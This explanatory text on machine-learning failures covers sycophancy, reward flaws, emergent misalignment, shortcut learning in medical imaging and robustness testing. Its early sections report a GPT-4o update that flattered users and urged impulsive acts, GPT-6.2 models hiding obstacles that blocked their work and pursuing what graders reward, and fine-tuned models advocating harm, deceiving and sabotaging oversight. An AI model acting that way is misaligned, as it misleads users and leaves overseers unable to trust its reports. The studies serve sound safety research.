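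People who rely on false answers can lose money. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 cases that did not exist. These lawyers also failed to check their citations, and the tracker's count does not show how much test scoring contributed to these fabrications.

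### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not identify anybody the update had harmed.

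The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

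A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The new signal changes which answer scores highest at a weight of 0.4, but not at 0.3. Several changes that are each harmless alone can together reverse the result in the same way. OpenAI has not published the real weights or the result of training without the new signal, so its explanation, though plausible, is unconfirmed.

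The tests before release gave little warning. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people also seemed to like the model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so this one partly repeated the error in the objective, much as a test set repeats annotators' mistakes when the same people labelled the training data.

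Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call", added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers are good.

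Developers have since reported related problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Artificial Analysis separately found that GPT-6.2 Sol omitted key facts more often than its predecessor in one coding test, where its score fell by 14 points. Such omissions may arise because a grader who sees only the finished work would reward them, but this is not established. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects something similar, writing in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, unlike the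 GPT-4o account, which came from the people who had set the rewards.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Fine-tuning can change far more than the behaviour in its examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. The original model and a model fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

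The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced it in four openly available models by training them on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. The people who created this advice had already removed any answers that safety classifiers flagged. For each model and subject, Vetter and colleagues also trained a control model on good advice from the same field. Another language model graded 240 answers from each trained model. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from the models trained on bad advice were misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 from the controls.

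In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results by training on wrong advice in eight fields. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers are less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training amplifies something the model already contains.

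Their leading candidate is a persona, a type of character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. They looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. On this account, a model trained on bad answers learns to play a character who would give them.

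Vetter and colleagues found evidence for the persona account in other models. Strengthening one feature in the largest of their four models raised its misalignment rate to 62%, and weakening certain features in misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1%. Features picked at random had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features they selected for their meaning caused misalignment, and the features that fine-tuning changed most did not have the strongest influence. The persona account explains a good deal about models that are already misaligned, but it is less useful for predicting which models will become misaligned.

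Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. None gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, so engineers cannot rely on a low loss to rule out misalignment.

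Not all bad data cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect examples. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Vetter and colleagues found that web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but question-and-answer pairs generated by a language model from the same material did. Scattered human mistakes in a dataset are therefore a less likely cause than thousands of consistently bad answers from a model. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

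The damage can be easy to reverse. In the insecure-code experiment, Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment completely by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. Other researchers have proposed ways to prevent the misalignment, including mixing safety examples into the training data and suppressing unwanted concepts inside the network during fine-tuning. In a method called inoculation prompting, researchers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to learn to produce it unasked. This fits the result with the computer security class. The model still needs testing after any of these methods, because it may have learned to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, which ordinary questions will not reveal.

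### Checking the objective before and during training

Before training, engineers can calculate by hand what lazy strategies would score. For a language model, these include always guessing, always declining, always agreeing with the user and giving the longest possible answer. If any of them would score higher than competent, honest answers would, the objective needs to change. This check would have exposed the flaw in the rule that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

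Reward models are harder to check by hand, because nobody knows in advance which answers they will score highly. Engineers can write several hundred pairs of answers where people agree which is better, and count how often the reward ranks them correctly. They should count separately for each kind of case, since a reward that is right for 95% of all pairs may still score flattery higher whenever a user describes a personal plan. They should also test the full combination of rewards with the intended weights. OpenAI's separate checks on each change to GPT-4o could not show how the changes would act together.

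Another check approximates the effect of training without changing the model. The model generates 100 answers to each prompt, and engineers select the one with the highest reward. People then compare it with a randomly chosen answer, without knowing which is which. If they often prefer the random answer, or find the highest-reward answers full of praise and false confidence, training on this reward will probably make the model worse. Good results are less conclusive, because a long training run can lead the model to produce unusual answers that would not appear among 100 samples.

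Training is meant to raise the reward, so a rising reward does not show that the model is improving. Engineers need at least one measure that is not part of the reward, such as blind ratings by experts. If the reward keeps rising while the experts' ratings level off or fall, the model is probably exploiting the objective, and engineers should stop training and read its answers.

Some simple counts can give an earlier warning:

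- how often the model says that it does not know, which should not fall much faster than its knowledge grows
- the average length of its answers
- how often it accepts a false statement from the user

To test whether a model agrees with users even when they are wrong, engineers can ask it the same 500 factual questions twice, adding a wrong suggestion from the user the second time. If accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, the model is changing correct answers to match the user's suggestions.

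Engineers who fine-tune a model on a narrow task should also test it on unrelated topics. If they train it to answer questions about car maintenance, for example, they should regularly ask it about money, health and politics, and compare its answers with those it gave before the training. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's internal features as well, because the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did.

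An independent measure gradually loses its value if engineers keep using it to choose between versions. If they train 50 versions and release the one with the best expert ratings, those ratings have become part of the objective, and that version may have won because its faults are ones the experts tend to overlook. It is worth reserving one set of questions and one group of testers for a final check just before release, and giving those testers the authority to delay the release.

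## Finding shortcuts and removing them

Even with correct labels, working code and a sensible objective, a network may learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. A network that relies on the marker can pass a held-out test and then fail at another hospital.

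### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Most of the ill patients come from one hospital, which places a metal marker in the corner of its images.

| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

A rule based only on the marker classifies 950 of the 1,000 images (95%) correctly. A held-out test set from the same source has the same proportions, so the rule scores about 95% there too. At a hospital without markers, it classifies every patient as healthy and misses all the ill ones. If a tenth of that hospital's patients are ill, the rule is still 90% accurate there.

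The loss measures only how well the outputs match the labels, so how much a feature can reduce it depends only on how well that feature predicts the labels. A network that gives every image a probability of 0.5 has an average logarithmic loss of 0.69. Using the marker alone cuts this to 0.20. If signs in the lungs point to the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there is a marker, using them alone cuts the loss only to 0.50.

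A network that uses both features still fails at the new hospital. In the training data, a marker multiplies the odds of illness by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and its absence divides them by 19. Signs in the lungs multiply the odds by only 0.8/0.2 = 4. The network therefore gives an ill patient with those signs but no marker odds of 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. No other way of combining the two features would do better on the training data, so training for longer on the same images would not help.

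*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that real networks also tend to prefer features that are easy to learn. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums. A large network can memorise the few training images that contradict its shortcut, so its training results look perfect. In one of the study's datasets, a network classified every training image correctly, but among new images that contradicted the shortcut, it got only 1.8% right in its worst group.

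### What the X-ray models had learned

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

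The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It did much worse within each hospital, reaching 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In Indiana it reached 0.815. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861, because Mount Sinai supplied 27% of the two hospitals' images but 91% of their pneumonia cases.

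Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, on average, almost three-quarters of an image's regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the network exploited this, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

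| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, where the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled images. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

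A single hospital can contain the same kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the ward patients had pneumonia more often. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

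Early COVID-19 models had an even easier shortcut. Several research teams had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained only on Spanish images, even though those positive and negative cases came from the same region.

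DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. When they swapped the left–right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the researchers' department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021).

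Neither study reports harm to a patient, but later work describes a lack of usable tools. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review, conducted a year into the pandemic, that found no clinically viable models for COVID-19 images. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason and adds that more data do not necessarily help.

Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checks datasets with networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate positive images from negative ones, its property is available as a shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It would not reveal other shortcuts, such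 as markers or the patient's position. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) still describes shortcuts as a major concern in medical imaging, and covers newer methods that try to prevent them during training, for example by using records of where radiologists look.

### Traces of cameras and compression

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. A camera's lens and settings leave slight patterns in the pixels, and so do resizing and JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these traces predict what a picture shows and whether networks use them.

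They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are independent and 1 when they are perfectly associated:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, *n* is the number of images, and *k* is the number of categories in the property with fewer categories. *V* between JPEG settings and labels was 0.047 in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, although their training also differed in minor ways.

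LAION is a collection of web images with captions instead of labels. In the version the researchers used, about 40 million images still carried camera data, and they sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics. Camera settings varied by topic, with football pictures tending to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In a random sample of 6.4 million images, *V* between the topics and the camera data was 0.255. The researchers also selected two samples of the same size with values of 0.396 and 0.166. Of the networks trained on these three samples, the one trained on the sample with the strongest association was the most easily misled by camera type and the worst at recognising objects. The values for LAION and ImageNet are not comparable, because they describe different properties with different numbers of categories.

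The JPEG experiment isolates the cause better. The researchers defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise, and trained a separate network for each of several values of *p*. At *p* = 1, an image's setting narrows its possible classes from 1,000 to about 45.

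Weak associations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the original test images, but strong ones did, and the loss grew with *p*. When the researchers recompressed the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with *p* instead. The networks that did worst on the original images would therefore have scored highest on a held-out test set from the same source as the training images. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

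One experiment measured a network's sensitivity to image compression by classifying each test image according to the reference images that the network represented most similarly. In one run, only the reference images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, all the reference images except those of the correct class did. A network unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both runs, so the difference in accuracy shows how much compression affects it. A similar test compared images from smartphones and digital cameras.

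They then tried augmentation on the original ImageNet. Blurring the training images reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both. The researchers also tried adding a correction layer to the trained network. They trained a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, then trained the layer to make those predictions uninformative while keeping the layer's output close to the original features. They alternated these two steps ten times.

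| Network | Distraction by JPEG | By resizing | By camera type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| With blur, colour changes and greyscale | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| With the added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| With both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The distraction figures are differences in percentage points and are small for ordinary photographs. Removing most of the distraction lowered accuracy by less than two points. The augmentations also raised accuracy on sketches of the same objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. In a medical collection, where each hospital has its own scanners and mix of patients, the association can be far stronger than in ImageNet. Synthetic data do not avoid the problem either, since networks trained on images from a generator with uniform compression were about as sensitive as those trained on real images.

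### Detecting a shortcut

Engineers who suspect a particular shortcut can test the network on cases where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and shortcut. In the X-ray example, the marker rule classifies 95% of all images correctly, but its accuracy is 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. Its average group accuracy is therefore 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

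Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, applied such a test to sound. They trained networks on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with a second sound, then tested them on recordings with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the network's success at recognising the target and its success at rejecting other sounds.

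| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | Network trained without companion: present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

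The clock never became a shortcut, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a network uses it. The last two columns also matter because the two tests used different recordings of the target. The network trained on birds without wind also did better on the windy recordings, by 0.083, so easier recordings may account for nearly half of the 0.176 drop in the bird row. They do not explain the drop for liquids.

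Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so sex remains a usable shortcut if more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a network may learn to detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. The network could pass tests at every hospital and still miss patients who don't have a tube yet.

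Attribution maps can suggest shortcuts that nobody suspected. They show how much each part of an image contributed to the output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output score and works backwards. Each unit *j* divides its relevance *R* among the units *i* that feed it, in proportion to their contributions *z*:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

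The total stays the same from layer to layer. If the score for pneumonia is 3.0, for example, the map might assign 2.4 to the marker and 0.6 to the lungs. Maps can mislead because they show only where the evidence is. If a hospital's stain gives its tissue samples a pink tint, a map will highlight the tissue whether the network relies on the tint or on the cancer cells. A few reassuring maps also prove little, because those images may not contain the shortcut.

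Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes it practical to examine thousands of maps. It computes a map for every image and groups similar ones, and a person then judges what each group has in common. Delzer and Bender found it reliable only for simple, obvious shortcuts. In one set of tissue images, it grouped samples by a black bar across a few pictures and missed the tint that distinguished the hospitals. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they had to draw the groups by hand, and they already knew which shortcut they were looking for.

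Bolaños and colleagues used language models for the same purpose. They isolated the moments of sound that most affected each decision, had six models describe them, and kept the descriptions that at least three models agreed on. This exposed three of the four shortcuts. The fourth was wind, which the method described only as "continuous sound". The models also described some applause as an explosion and a small dog as sneezing, so someone has to listen to the recordings.

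Counterfactual edits give more direct evidence of cause. An engineer changes only the suspected feature and checks whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text. A language model proposes patterns as small programs, such as a check for the word "never", and statistical tests select those that predict a label. Another model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the relevant meaning. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the edits confirmed that the network BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and the network RoBERTa on six. The edits revealed no pattern that the networks relied on when judging whether reviews were positive.

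An edit meant to test one feature can mislead if it also changes another. Pasting a marker into an X-ray also creates an unnatural edge, so DeGrave and colleagues compared its effect with that of pasting in random patches. Image generators that search for the smallest change can produce faint noise that changes the model's answer but contains nothing a person would recognise. In specialised fields such as pathology, only an expert may be able to tell whether an edited image is realistic.

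### Repairing the network

The simplest repair is to change the data. When Zech and colleagues balanced their dataset so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the hospitals where it was trained. But balancing the 1,000 X-rays by discarding images would leave only 100, with 25 in each group. Engineers can instead collect more examples of the missing combinations. If they cannot, they can use one of several methods that change the training or the network.

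**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *n*_g is the number of images in group *g*. In the X-ray example, a network that uses only the marker has an average loss of 0.20, but its loss on the exceptions is 3.0. A network that uses only the lungs has a loss of 0.50 in every group. Minimising the worst-group loss therefore favours the lungs, even though the marker gives a lower average loss. In practice, training uses all groups at every step and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. Engineers must also limit how closely the network can fit the data, for instance by penalising large network weights and stopping training early. Otherwise the network can memorise the 50 exceptions, which makes the worst-group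 loss small without removing the shortcut.

**Last-layer retraining** assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Engineers freeze every layer except the last, then retrain that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group. This is quick, but the smallest group limits the size of the dataset. The images should be new to the network, because if it has memorised them, the loss is already near zero and retraining changes almost nothing.

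**Projection** removes the shortcut from the features inside the network. Engineers first compare images of one class, such as ill patients with and without a marker, to find the direction *v* in which the features change when a marker is present. Using a single class keeps the illness itself out of the comparison. They then replace each feature vector *a* with

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average for images without a marker. Suppose that the first number in a vector represents the marker and the second the lungs. If *a* is (5, 2) and the first number in *z* is 1, the result is (1, 2), so later layers can no longer tell that there was a marker. If the network represents marker and illness in overlapping directions, however, the projection erases some of the evidence of illness too. A related method leaves the features alone and adds a penalty to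 the loss when the output is sensitive to changes along *v*.

**Counterfactual augmentation** creates the missing combinations. A generator alters each training image until the network changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the patient in the altered image would have a different diagnosis. If only the marker has changed, the image keeps its original label and joins the training set, so an ill patient whose marker has been removed becomes another example of illness without a marker. The network then trains on the enlarged set. Engineers do not need to know the shortcut in advance or label the groups, but they need a good generator and much more computing time.

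### How well the repairs work

Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which means choosing between versions of a network. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of cases, and in the "asymmetric" ones it was unbalanced in only one class. The table gives the average group accuracy, in per cent, on large or separate test sets. The methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

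| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | Counterfactual augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's tint (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
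| Cancer in tissue; hospital's tint (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

Counterfactual augmentation came first on six of the nine datasets, but it had the advantage of a second network, trained on a balanced version of the data, in place of a human expert. The other methods had correct group labels but no such network. Bender also helped to develop counterfactual augmentation. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network being retrained had mostly memorised. It did much better on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images.

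On the symmetric cancer dataset, even the best repair reached a worst-group accuracy of only 68.7%, so the network still misclassified almost a third of one group. On the asymmetric version, counterfactual augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not find out why.

Choosing the best version of a repaired network was also a problem. If a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. If engineers try 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 99.7%.

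In the study, the researchers used validation scores to choose a projection for the follicles that reached 76.6% accuracy on the test, when a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. With group labels from SpRAy, many of which were wrong, the sensitivity penalty reduced accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%, and choosing by validation score was little better than choosing at random. Group DRO was less affected because it has few settings to tune, which leaves fewer chances to pick a version that scored well by luck.

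Delzer and Bender also cite five earlier benchmark studies, and in some of them ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. Those benchmarks did not include counterfactual augmentation or the sensitivity penalty, so they do not directly contradict the new results. The results also depend on the test conditions. When the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of cases and only eight exceptions are available for training, ordinary training has almost no chance of avoiding the shortcut, and any method that adds information about it has an advantage. That advantage may disappear when there are more exceptions, or when a new hospital differs in ways unrelated to the shortcut.

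Some repairs work on large datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped about 269,000 online comments using patterns they had discovered automatically, then used those groups to retrain the network's last layer. The network's worst-group accuracy in detecting toxic comments was 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups.

Engineers should therefore compare any repair with ordinary training that has had the same amount of tuning, and set aside enough exceptions to the shortcut to make the comparison meaningful. With 50 validation images in the rarest group instead of two, a network that is right half the time would almost never score 90%, even if engineers tried 20 versions. Those images may be more useful for validation than for training, because without them nobody can tell whether a repair has worked.

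## Testing on unfamiliar conditions and for rare failures

A held-out test covers only cases from the same source as the training data. Engineers have to run harder tests to learn how a network will perform at another hospital, in another city or in a rare emergency. They also need to work out how many cases those tests must contain for a good result to be meaningful.

### What a held-out test measures

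Suppose a network classifies a share *a* of *n* test cases correctly. If the cases are independent draws from a distribution *P*, then *a* is an estimate of the network's accuracy on *P*, with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 95% on 10,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so its true accuracy on *P* probably lies between 94.6% and 95.4%. More cases from the same source would narrow that range.

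Leakage makes this figure too high. It happens when information about the test cases reaches the network, or the people building it, before the test. For example, a random split may put four of a patient's six X-rays in the training data and two in the test set. The network can then get those two right by recognising the patient's ribs. If 30% of the test images have a near-copy in the training data, and the network is right on 99% of these and 85% of the rest, it scores 89%, but it would score 85% on new patients. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the data by patient, video clip or site before they do anything else, and then searching for near-duplicates across the split.

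Language models can also score well on public tests by recalling answers, because developers pretrain them on web text that may include the tests' questions and answers. Outsiders can seldom check whether it does, because developers rarely publish the training text.

Engineers also leak information when they use the test to choose between networks, as with the expert ratings and tiny validation sets described earlier. Choosing the highest scorer tends to overstate its accuracy, and a larger test reduces this error but does not remove it. If 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the best score on a test of 1,000 cases will average about 91.8%.

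### Networks that score alike but behave differently

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Both depend on the random seed, a number from which the computer generates its random choices. A different seed leads to different trained weights, and sometimes to a different rule that fits the data equally well. For example, one network may recognise pedestrians mainly by their heads and shoulders and another mainly by their legs. Both do well on ordinary images, but only the first still recognises pedestrians when a parked car hides their legs.

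D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on a held-out test. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a spread of about 0.11 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which use images that differ from the training data in a known way. On some sets of corrupted images, the copies' scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test, according to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021). Networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease had a similar problem with images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

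An engineer who picks the copy with the best held-out score is therefore choosing almost at random when it comes to performance on corrupted images. It is better to train several copies and run the same stress tests on each. If the results vary widely, the data and the objective do not determine how the network will behave in those conditions. Stress-test results for one copy also do not carry over to another. A company that retrains its pedestrian detector has to repeat the tests even if the code and data are the same, because the new copy may have learned a different rule.

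Large-scale pretraining did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues took a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times with different random seeds. The copies again scored similarly on the standard test but differed on the stress tests.

Later studies have mostly compared different pretrained models instead of copies of one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models that control simulated robot arms on eight tabletop tasks. The researchers ran each task in its standard form, then with 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 kinds made while it was working, such as moving an object or blocking the camera's view. Four of the models had almost the same success rate on the standard tasks:

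| Model | Standard tasks | Changes made beforehand | Of these, changes to the camera or its images | Changes made during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 46.3% | 64.6% |

A buyer relying on the standard score would have chosen FastWAM, which nearly always failed once the camera or its images changed. Some models reached for an object's usual position after the researchers had moved it, or made the usual grasping motion after the researchers had removed it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that this does not prove the models had memorised the tasks. The models differ in design and training data, so the gaps in the table do not show how much depends on the seed.

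*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that were not the main subject of the picture or had an unusual form. Ten leading models did notably worse on these than on ordinary questions. Some of the drop is due to selection, because the researchers chose objects that other image-and-text models matched only weakly to their names. The result shows that such cases are plentiful, but not how often users will meet them.

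### Tests that leave the training conditions

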